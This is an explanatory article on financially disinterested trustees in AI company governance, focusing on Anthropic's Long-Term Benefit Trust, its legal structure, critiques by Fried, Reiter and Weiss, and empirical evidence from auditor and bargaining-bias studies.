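# Financially disinterested trustees in AI company governance: conflicts of interest and how they are managed

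## What is a financially disinterested trustee?

A trustee holds property or powers for a purpose, or for other people, and may not use them for private gain. A financially disinterested trustee of a company also has no personal money at stake in its success and, most importantly, owns no shares in it. Some AI developers give such trustees power over their boards, hoping that they will weigh safety against profit more fairly than shareholders would.

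The main example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. The trustees own no part of Anthropic, yet they elect a majority of its directors, which is unusual by the standards of company law. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

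### How shareholders control an ordinary company

A company divides its ownership into shares. Owning shares, or rights to shares, is called equity. An ordinary share gives its owner both a vote and a claim on money, through dividends and whatever price a buyer will pay for the share.

Shareholders rarely vote on how to run the business. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter makes the board of directors responsible for managing a corporation. The board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else. Shareholders elect the directors, and H2O's *DGCL Sec. 211*, part of a free online law casebook, describes this yearly election as when they have the most say.

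When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it began with what ties directors to shareholders. Only shareholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for failing in their legal duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares, which gives them a personal stake in the share price. A director who holds $2 million of stock gains $200,000 if the price rises by 10%, and loses as much if a costly delay lowers it by 10%. Lawyers have long argued about whether directors may put customers or the general public ahead of shareholders. Anthropic did not take a side, reasoning that every means of holding directors to account pushes them towards the shareholders' financial interests anyway.

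### What a public benefit corporation changes, and what it leaves alone

Anthropic uses a different Delaware legal form, the public benefit corporation, which is still a for-profit company with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

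In practice this gives a board discretion. Suppose the directors hold back a profitable AI model because they think it dangerous. A shareholder who sues them over the lost income will struggle to win, because the statute treats directors as having done their duty to shareholders if their decision was informed, was disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The drawback is that directors who weigh the danger and release the model anyway get the same protection.

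A member of the public who thinks the directors struck the balance badly can do very little about it. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, gave Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, so 2% was then about $19 billion of stock. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is a little over a millionth of the company, so many more shareholders could sue. The law also requires the company to send shareholders a progress report at least once every two years,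 but the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

A conflict of interest is a tie or private interest that could sway, or seem to sway, a person's judgment in a role held for others. Under the Delaware Code, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict when the board is trading profit against public safety, unless the same holding would be a conflict in an ordinary company. A director can therefore own a large amount of company stock and still make a "disinterested" decision under the statute. Anthropic's trustees have to meet a much stricter standard.

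Anthropic itself concluded in 2023 that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to care. It thought this gap was especially serious for AI because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who never agreed to the deal. Customers and workers can bargain with a company over terms, but people harmed by a misused AI model can't do so if they have never dealt with its maker.

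### Directors and trustees

Directors and trustees are both fiduciaries. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course texts, defines a fiduciary as a person to whom others entrust power for someone else's benefit. Directors and trustees differ in whom they serve and in what they may gain from the role.

A director of a bakery chain votes on whether to open new shops and whether to replace the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its company law, explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. She may well own shares herself and get richer along with the other owners if the chain prospers, which most people would think is a good thing.

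For example, an uncle might look after money that a grandmother left for a child's education. He decides where to invest it and when to pay the school. He may draw a fee if the terms allow one, but he may not borrow the money for his own business or keep any of the investment gains. The money is for the child, who can take him to court if he misuses it.

Anthropic's Trust resembles the uncle's case, except that it has no named beneficiary like the child. It is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, and Delaware law permits this. Its aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

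If a trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to act when the trustees neglect their duties. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough part of the company for long enough. They mention nobody outside the company and its investors. Humanity is the intended beneficiary in the everyday sense, but on this account nobody can represent it in court, and much the same is true under the public benefit corporation.

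### Having no stake and being independent

An independent trustee has no ties of any kind to the people they oversee, including pay, employment, funding and friendship. Having no financial stake is one part of independence, so a trustee who owns no shares may still lack it.

A trustee can be financially disinterested without being independent. Similarly, a school science fair judge whose niece is competing is not independent, even if she has no financial stake in who wins. A judge from another town who has never met any of the families and wants nothing from the school is both financially disinterested and independent.

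Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees tend to conflate financial disinterest with independence in the wider sense. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic called the trustees independent of its management and investors, and explained that they hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. These terms are good evidence of financial disinterest but rather weak evidence of wider independence.

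A rule against owning shares does not address a trustee's tie to a company that might later employ them. Kahn reported that in August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn's report gives no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

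### Anthropic's Trust in outline

In 2021, soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first major investment documents. It spent the next two years revising the legal structure, before the committee was due to elect anyone. In 2023 it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold.

Class T stock makes the rest of the arrangement possible because it gives the Trust votes for directors without the financial claim that comes with an ordinary share. Morley and colleagues noted that the shares at first carried a very small financial claim, but they had no economic rights by the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

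Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year, and the trustees have elected their successors since, in consultation with the company. The original five all ran organisations outside Anthropic:

- Jason Matheny, of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, of the global development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
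- Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures US

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. The members were Shah, Bernanke, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

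The Trust could at first elect one of the board's five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust elects four of them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, in early October 2026 the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held three of those seats, and the fourth was vacant. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and since the public offering a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders has held just over half of the votes in those elections.

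Anthropic's trustees choose and remove directors, receive advance notice of certain major actions, and advise, but they do not run the company or sit on its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had in mind a role for them in rare decisions with very large consequences, such as whether its leaders test new models carefully for catastrophic risks when a rival might get to market first. It did not expect them to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy. The no-equity rule applies only to the trustees. Delaware law lets the directors they elect own shares, so the disinterested people are one step removed from the decisions.

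The Trust is financially disinterested, but its control of a majority of board seats has let Anthropic relax a common safeguard of independence. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because of the Trust's control, the exchange counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some of the usual requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

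OpenAI applied the same idea before Anthropic did. In 2019 it allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's board members to hold financial stakes in its new commercial arm, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That rule applied to the board itself, whereas Anthropic's applies to a separate body above the board.

### Bias, knowledge and power

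Whether an arrangement like this protects anyone depends on the answers to three separate questions, but people who praise or dismiss it often answer only one.

Owning no shares in the company removes one strong reason for a trustee to favour profit. Other sources of bias remain, including the hope of a job, a funder's wishes, and loyalty to the people who offered the trustee the seat.

Having no financial stake may make trustees less motivated to stay informed and to act. An investor with a fortune in the company has a strong reason to read the accounts closely, while a trustee needs some other motive. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to ask the company for information, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidences. The trustees decide for themselves whether to ask awkward questions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes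 Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Trustees also need power, because a fair-minded and well-informed trustee can still be overruled. Anthropic's trustees can replace four directors, but Frazier found no explicit rule in the company's prospectus on who makes the final decision about releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Even a clear legal right may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounted that four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

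## Why might people with no stake judge safety better?

Anthropic's case for the Trust begins with externalities. Most businesses produce some. A factory pollutes a river, a bank takes risks that could bring down other banks, and a laboratory makes discoveries that its rivals go on to use. In 2023 Anthropic argued that the larger these side effects are, the worse ordinary company law serves the people who feel them. The rest of its reasoning goes roughly like this:

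1. Advanced AI may have larger side effects than any earlier technology, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity itself.
2. The general public can't bargain with the company over those risks.
3. Directors answer to shareholders, even in a public benefit corporation.
4. Some directors should therefore answer to someone who does not profit from the company.

This explains why shareholders alone should not choose an AI developer's board, but not why five private citizens should do it rather than a government regulator. Anthropic's answer was that AI is advancing too fast for laws and social norms to keep up.

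### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a new AI model. The release has a 99% chance of going well and earning the company $20 billion, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs the public $10 trillion.

| | Release goes well (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
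| Shareholders | +$20 billion | −$1 trillion | +$9.8 billion |
| Shareholders and public together | +$20 billion | −$11 trillion | −$90.2 billion |
| Overseer with $5 million of shares | +$100,000 | −$5 million | +$49,000 |
| Overseer with no shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shareholders' average is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000, or $9.8 billion, so they should want the release. The public's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, which is $100 billion, and counting it turns the total into a loss of $90.2 billion. Shareholders can leave that $100 billion out because they can never lose more than their shares are worth. (The example also leaves out whatever the public gains from a good release, which could be a lot.)

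An overseer with $5 million of shares owns five millionths of the company and can expect to gain about $49,000 by approving. As a member of the public, the same overseer has an expected loss of only $12.50, because a $10 trillion loss spread over 8 billion people is $1,250 each, and the chance of it is 1%.

Giving up the shares removes the overseer's $49,000 incentive to approve, but it doesn't create a motive to protect the public. The only financial reason to refuse is still the $12.50, and an overseer who doesn't much care about the outcome might simply agree with whoever is in the room.

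### Self-dealing and honest bias

A director who believes the 1% figure but approves the release for the money is self-dealing. This is a familiar problem in company law, and it breaches a director's duty of loyalty.

Bias is harder to deal with because real boards never get a reliable 1% figure. They have to judge the danger from test results and staff opinions. A director who wants the launch to go ahead might look at the same evidence and honestly put the risk at 0.1%. The release would then be worth about $9 billion on average, even after counting the public's losses (0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 11,000), so the director would vote yes in good faith. Making directors declare their interests doesn't help much if they sincerely believe their shares didn't affect them. Psychologists have run experiments on how far money shifts honest judgment. If the effect is real, it is a good reason to ban shareholding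 outright instead of trusting overseers to set their interests aside.

Banning directors from owning shares would not remove every influence that profit has on their judgment. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" at OpenAI, where many directors of the controlling nonprofit also sit on the commercial company's board. That concern applies even to directors who would not gain personally. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe another incentive at OpenAI. The nonprofit owns part of the company, and its directors decide which causes receive the money, so higher profits give them more to spend on things they care about.

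### Overseers with nothing to lose

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard University, make the fullest case against overseers with no financial stake, whom they call "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can normally reward good work and punish bad work. Shareholders can pay a director in shares because profit can be measured. Benefit to humanity can't be measured in the same way, so Fried and Reiter conclude that a company cannot give these overseers incentives to pursue it.

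A bonus for every year without a disaster would reward a trustee for blocking everything, and a bonus for successful releases would create the same conflict of interest as owning shares.

According to Fried and Reiter, most critics expect overseers with no financial stake to do too little, because they will give way to the investors, business partners and founders the company needs. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard accepts that directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to follow investors' wishes, but asks "are they more likely to choose what is best for society?"

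Fried and Reiter worry that overseers may also do too much, and their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disagreements stayed private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

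Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, put the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, though the dispute may not have caused all of it. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors had tried to stop. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board similarly harmed both investors and its own cause in 2023.

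This is weak evidence that overseers with nothing to lose will be lazy, because the Ben & Jerry's directors cared a great deal. However, they had little reason to consider the cost to Unilever, and they lacked the power to enforce their decision. There are also only two cases, and Fried discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, the cases are a fair warning that people acting on conviction can make bad decisions when someone else pays for them.

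Fried and Reiter accept the narrower claim behind Anthropic's Trust, that its trustees will give the mission more weight than investors would because they are not investors. They also prefer Anthropic's version to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of shareholders can end the arrangement. Fried told Gioino that this restrains the trustees "because they don't want to be thrown out". But because the threat comes from shareholders, it discourages trustees from doing too much and, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, makes them more likely to do too little.

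### What outsiders don't know

Judging safety well takes an understanding of the risks as well as good intentions. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) separates a "conflict problem", in which managers knowingly put something else ahead of the public, from a "competence problem", in which they mean well but get the risk wrong. Weiss considers it hardly controversial that overseers without a stake are less conflicted than profit-seeking managers. But these overseers probably know less about the technology than the founders, who have spent years on it and see it every day.

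How much having no financial stake helps depends on the product. If an AI system chooses targets for nuclear missiles, losing control of it would obviously be a catastrophe, and the hard part is working out whether that could happen. Weiss thinks founders may be the better judges in that case, even with their financial interest. An AI that picks songs may be simple software, but its effect on culture is hard to foresee, so an outsider with a background in public policy could judge it better.

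Having the founders advise the overseers only partly fixes this. The overseers have no reason to doubt founders who warn that their own product is dangerous, but when founders truthfully say it is safe, the overseers may suspect a financial motive and block it anyway. The overseers' mistakes will therefore tend towards too much caution.

In the invented example, if the true risk is 0.1% but a nervous outsider thinks it is 1%, the outsider blocks a release worth about $9 billion. If the true risk is 1% but an eager insider thinks it is 0.1%, the release goes ahead at an expected cost of about $90 billion, ten times as much. But if a disaster would cost the public only $1 trillion, the outsider's mistake costs about $18 billion and the insider's only $0.2 billion. Accepting less expert overseers would therefore be a bad trade for an ordinary software company, and the case for it at Anthropic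 depends heavily on the company's claim that AI's side effects could be enormous.

Trustees can be experts too. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first five trustees, is an AI safety researcher. The four in office in late October 2026 were known for their work in other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". These trustees may be very good at choosing directors, which is their main power, but would probably need help to challenge the company's engineers on a technical question.

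### Shareholders don't want a disaster either

Investors, like everyone else, would be exposed to a danger that threatened humanity. Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders would strongly oppose directors who were protecting humanity from a real danger. They add that shareholders who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

Shareholders would plausibly refuse a release out of self-interest when the danger is large and obvious. In the invented example, they would refuse if they thought the chance of disaster was above about 2%, because they would expect to lose money. But the public should want to refuse at anything above about 0.18%, because it has $10 trillion to lose and the company is worth only $1 trillion. Whether the overseer counts the public's losses matters only between those two figures, where the release is good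 for shareholders but bad for everyone taken together.

### When safety needs money

Anthropic makes another argument for listening to shareholders. It said in 2023 that useful safety research requires work on the most advanced models, which commercial success helps to pay for, and that it can push rivals towards better safety only if it remains a serious competitor. Morley and colleagues describe the founders as believing that safety and profit go together. On this view, a trustee who ignored the company's commercial success would be bad for safety as well.

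Competition makes the problem worse. Fried and Reiter argue that careful overseers at one or two companies will do society little good, because rivals without such overseers will rush to take up any profitable project the careful companies abandon. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had released one at least as good.

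Even an overseer who cares only about society may have to give in to investors. Weiss imagines a young company that could add a safety feature to its first product, raising the product's value to society by 10 units but making it less profitable. Its only investor threatens to withdraw and close the company unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. Closing is worth zero to society. The overseer picks whatever is best for society each time:

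| Value without feature | Value with feature | Choice if left alone | Choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature (15) | Release without feature (5) | 10 |

In the last row, the overseer gives in for good reason, because a less safe product is still better than none. Weiss notes that only someone determined to reduce risk whatever the consequences would always resist, and that such a person would also harm society.

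Anthropic is in a much stronger position than this imaginary company. Mowshowitz calculated from its October 2026 filing that it had $131 billion on hand and was bringing in more cash than it spent. No single investor could put it out of business by leaving. But Mowshowitz also estimated that it had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it still can't disregard investors.

The argument that commercial success funds safety work has some merit, but a company could use it to defend almost any release. Someone has to decide when it is true and when it is an excuse. A person whose wealth rises with the share price is badly placed to judge this, which is a point in favour of trustees who own no shares.

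### What might replace money as a motive

Many people, including judges and nurses, work hard without owning a share of the result. The Trust's designers are relying on conviction, reputation and legal duty to motivate trustees to do the same.

Conviction is the hardest to check from outside. Anthropic said it looked for "strong character" in its first trustees. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic quoted him as saying he was honoured and would "try to contribute in any way I can to this critical mission". There's no reason to doubt him, but the statement is weak evidence of conviction because most people say something similar when they take up a post.

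Reputation influences trustees partly through their one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say are meant to ensure that fellow trustees re-evaluate them often. A former head of the Federal Reserve also has a good name to protect. But when disasters are rare, it is hard to tell from outcomes who judged well. A trustee who wrongly accepts a 1% risk of disaster will look sensible 99 times out of 100, while one who rightly blocks the release will seem to most people to have cost the company $20 billion, with no disaster to point to. Concern for reputation could therefore push trustees towards approval, especially if they mostly hear from people at the company.

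Legal duty gives trustees only limited reason to prioritize safety. The Trust's purpose covers profit as well as the public benefit, and Fried and Reiter point out that trustees are always free to put investors first. Only the company and its shareholders appear able to enforce the duty, and they seem more likely to challenge a trustee for sacrificing too much profit than for being too lax about safety.

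Tallarita himself thinks independence from executives and investors is not enough. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks directors also need encouragement to pursue the social goal, perhaps through outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives designed for the purpose. He also suggests trying to make safety profitable, so that shareholders want it too. That could help with many ordinary harms, but it would help less with the disaster in the invented example, where the company would have no money left to pay for the damage even if the law required it to.

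## What do studies outside AI show about overseers with no stake?

Too few AI companies have trustees like Anthropic's for a statistical comparison, so the best evidence comes from studies of other people who check on businesses. Auditors are the most useful group to study because someone else can repeat their work and see whether they reported truthfully. The studies are decent evidence that overseers report more honestly when the business has less influence over them. They also suggest that a business can gain this influence without giving the overseer shares, for instance by choosing the overseer.

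### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required many of its dirtier plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

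The court that set up this system foresaw the danger and barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could also lose its certificate for filing a false report. These rules had little effect. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what the researchers thought it cost to take and test the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

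The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had a second team make unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
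4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the second team's.

Late in the second year, the researchers sent the second team to some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. The researchers thought such readings were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

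| | Auditors' readings | Second team's readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the second team found, so some false reporting continued.

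The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. This result is less solid than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. The estimate drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up most had been far above it.

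The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the study. More truthful audits would probably have reduced air and water pollution much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

### Choosing the overseer

The Gujarat auditors were biased because a plant could choose a lenient auditor and drop a strict one. A rule against owning shares in the plants would not have changed that, so the experiment is better evidence for independence in the wide sense than for financial disinterest alone.

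The study also bears on the worry that Anthropic's Trust is a gamble on the trustees' characters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. Better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain this difference, because the firms were the same. Character surely matters, but the terms on which people work can also change their behaviour a great deal.

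Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes produced the results, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not assign the timing at random, so something else might have changed at the same moment.

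If the bonuses were important, Gujarat's approach would be harder to copy at an AI company. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney about ten days later and show whether the auditor had been right. Outside experts could also repeat an AI company's safety tests, but that wouldn't show whether a trustee was right to decide that a 1% risk of disaster was too high.

The laboratory experiment described in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* helped to separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Participants acted as auditors judging whether a supplier behaved responsibly. Those whom the supplier both chose and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence against it looked bad, but those whom it only paid were not. The lenient auditors were no more likely than the others to believe that the supplier was behaving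 well, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

Gujarat's later reform fits this finding. According to J-PAL, in 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random. The plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they can't choose the auditor.

*Realigning Auditors' Accountability* reports a related experiment on financial auditors. Audit quality rose when an independent third party, rather than the company's manager, hired the auditor and the auditor was told to think of investors as the client. It rose even though the third party picked auditors at random. As in Gujarat, the researchers changed more than one thing, so the reminder about whom the auditor served may explain part of the improvement.

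Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so a trustee owes the company less than an auditor hired by a plant owes the plant, but more than an auditor assigned by a computer does. The Trust's written purpose might also help, as the reminder about investors did, although under it trustees must serve several interests at once, including the company's pursuit of profit.

### Bias that people don't notice

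The auditors in Gujarat who invented readings must have known what they were doing. Experiments on negotiation provide better evidence about unconscious bias, such as that of a director who sincerely convinces themselves that a 1% risk is only 0.1%.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed studies they had run with colleagues. Many used the same lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each guessed how much a judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 earned a small bonus. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and delay cost both money.

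Across these experiments, people playing the motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as people playing the driver did (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Both sides had read the same pages and stood to gain from guessing correctly, so bluffing is unlikely to explain the gap.

The 1995 experiment also varied whether people learned which side they were on before or after they read the testimony. Pairs who knew beforehand were less likely to settle, probably because people weigh evidence in their own favour as they read it, and a fair first impression is harder to bias later. If so, a director who sells her shares the day before a vote may not be much fairer for it, because she has already read the test results as an owner. A trustee who never held shares doesn't have this problem.

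The size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success because the results were mostly in the same direction as the original ones. The original numbers are not a reliable guide to boardrooms, but the general pattern has replicated reasonably well.

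Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 business students negotiate the same lawsuit in pairs, and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 rather than $21,800. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, and they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves.

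An AI company shouldn't rely on asking its directors to write down the best case against a release before they vote. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 law students at twelve American law schools a similar exercise meant to correct bias, but the students' views of a fair settlement still favoured their own client.

### Taking a side without being paid to

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of working for someone. They began with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is modest, but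 it came only from a line in the instructions, as the auditors had no real client to please.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each of them on the price of a company. After giving their advice, the agents estimated the company's true value, and only the experimenter saw their estimates. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

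The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some could hope for further business from their client. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from favouring their client, gave estimates that did so. The agents also underestimated this bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

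The experiment had only 56 agents across six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, and a few dollars is a poor proxy for millions in stock. The result therefore doesn't show that money is harmless. The safer conclusion is that removing the money does not by itself make an adviser neutral.

A third experiment, with another 112 people and flat fees for every agent, tested whether friendliness with clients increased the bias. Some agents chatted with their clients about their home towns and hobbies, some only exchanged paperwork with them, and some never met them. All three groups leaned towards their own side. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

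Anthropic's trustees are in a better position than these agents because nobody has asked them to argue the company's side. Its executives and directors are closer to the agents, since they spend much of their time making the case for the company to customers and investors. The risk is that a trustee gradually drifts into that role, for example by publicly defending the company and later having to judge it.

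### Independent directors and profits

Most directors of large American companies are independent by stock exchange standards, which roughly means that they don't work for the company or do significant business with it. However, they often own its shares. A trustee who owns no shares but has other ties to the company is in almost the opposite position, so research on these directors is a weak guide to how such a trustee would behave.

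Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, describe their study as the first large one to test over a long period whether companies with more independent boards perform better. They scored each board by subtracting the fraction of insiders from the fraction of independent directors, so a board of ten with seven independent directors and two insiders would score 0.5. Companies with higher scores did no better than the others.

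Bhagat and Black found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, so a simple comparison could make those directors look worse than they are. Even so, Bhagat and Black found no sign that adding independent directors helped.

Later results are mixed. Some researchers found that companies with more independent boards had better operating performance between 2003 and 2007, after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002 had pushed American companies to appoint independent directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) calls the clean evidence on such requirements limited and contested. To get more, it describes comparing companies that had to replace directors to meet the new rules with companies that could relabel existing directors as independent under the rules' definition. This comparison helps separate the effect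 of new directors from the effect of everything else that happened in those years.

Even a perfect study of this kind would reveal little about safety, because when trustees do their job by stopping a profitable but dangerous release, the accounts record a loss. Counting disasters would be fairer but impractical. Suppose good trustees halve the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 4,700 years of records, added up across companies, from companies with such trustees and another 4,700 from companies without them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Researchers would do better to count smaller and more frequent failures, as the Gujarat team did with false readings.

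### Companies that foundations control

Foundations control several large companies in northern Europe, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners, and its board members can't keep the dividends it receives. These board members are probably the closest match in ordinary business to overseers who have power over a company but no personal claim on its profits.

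Earlier research had found that foundation-owned companies performed about as well as those with ordinary investors. Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied 113 such companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 to see why some did better than others. Companies with more "managerial distance" did better, meaning roughly those where the foundation's board stayed separate from the company's management. In later work, Thomsen and other co-authors found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

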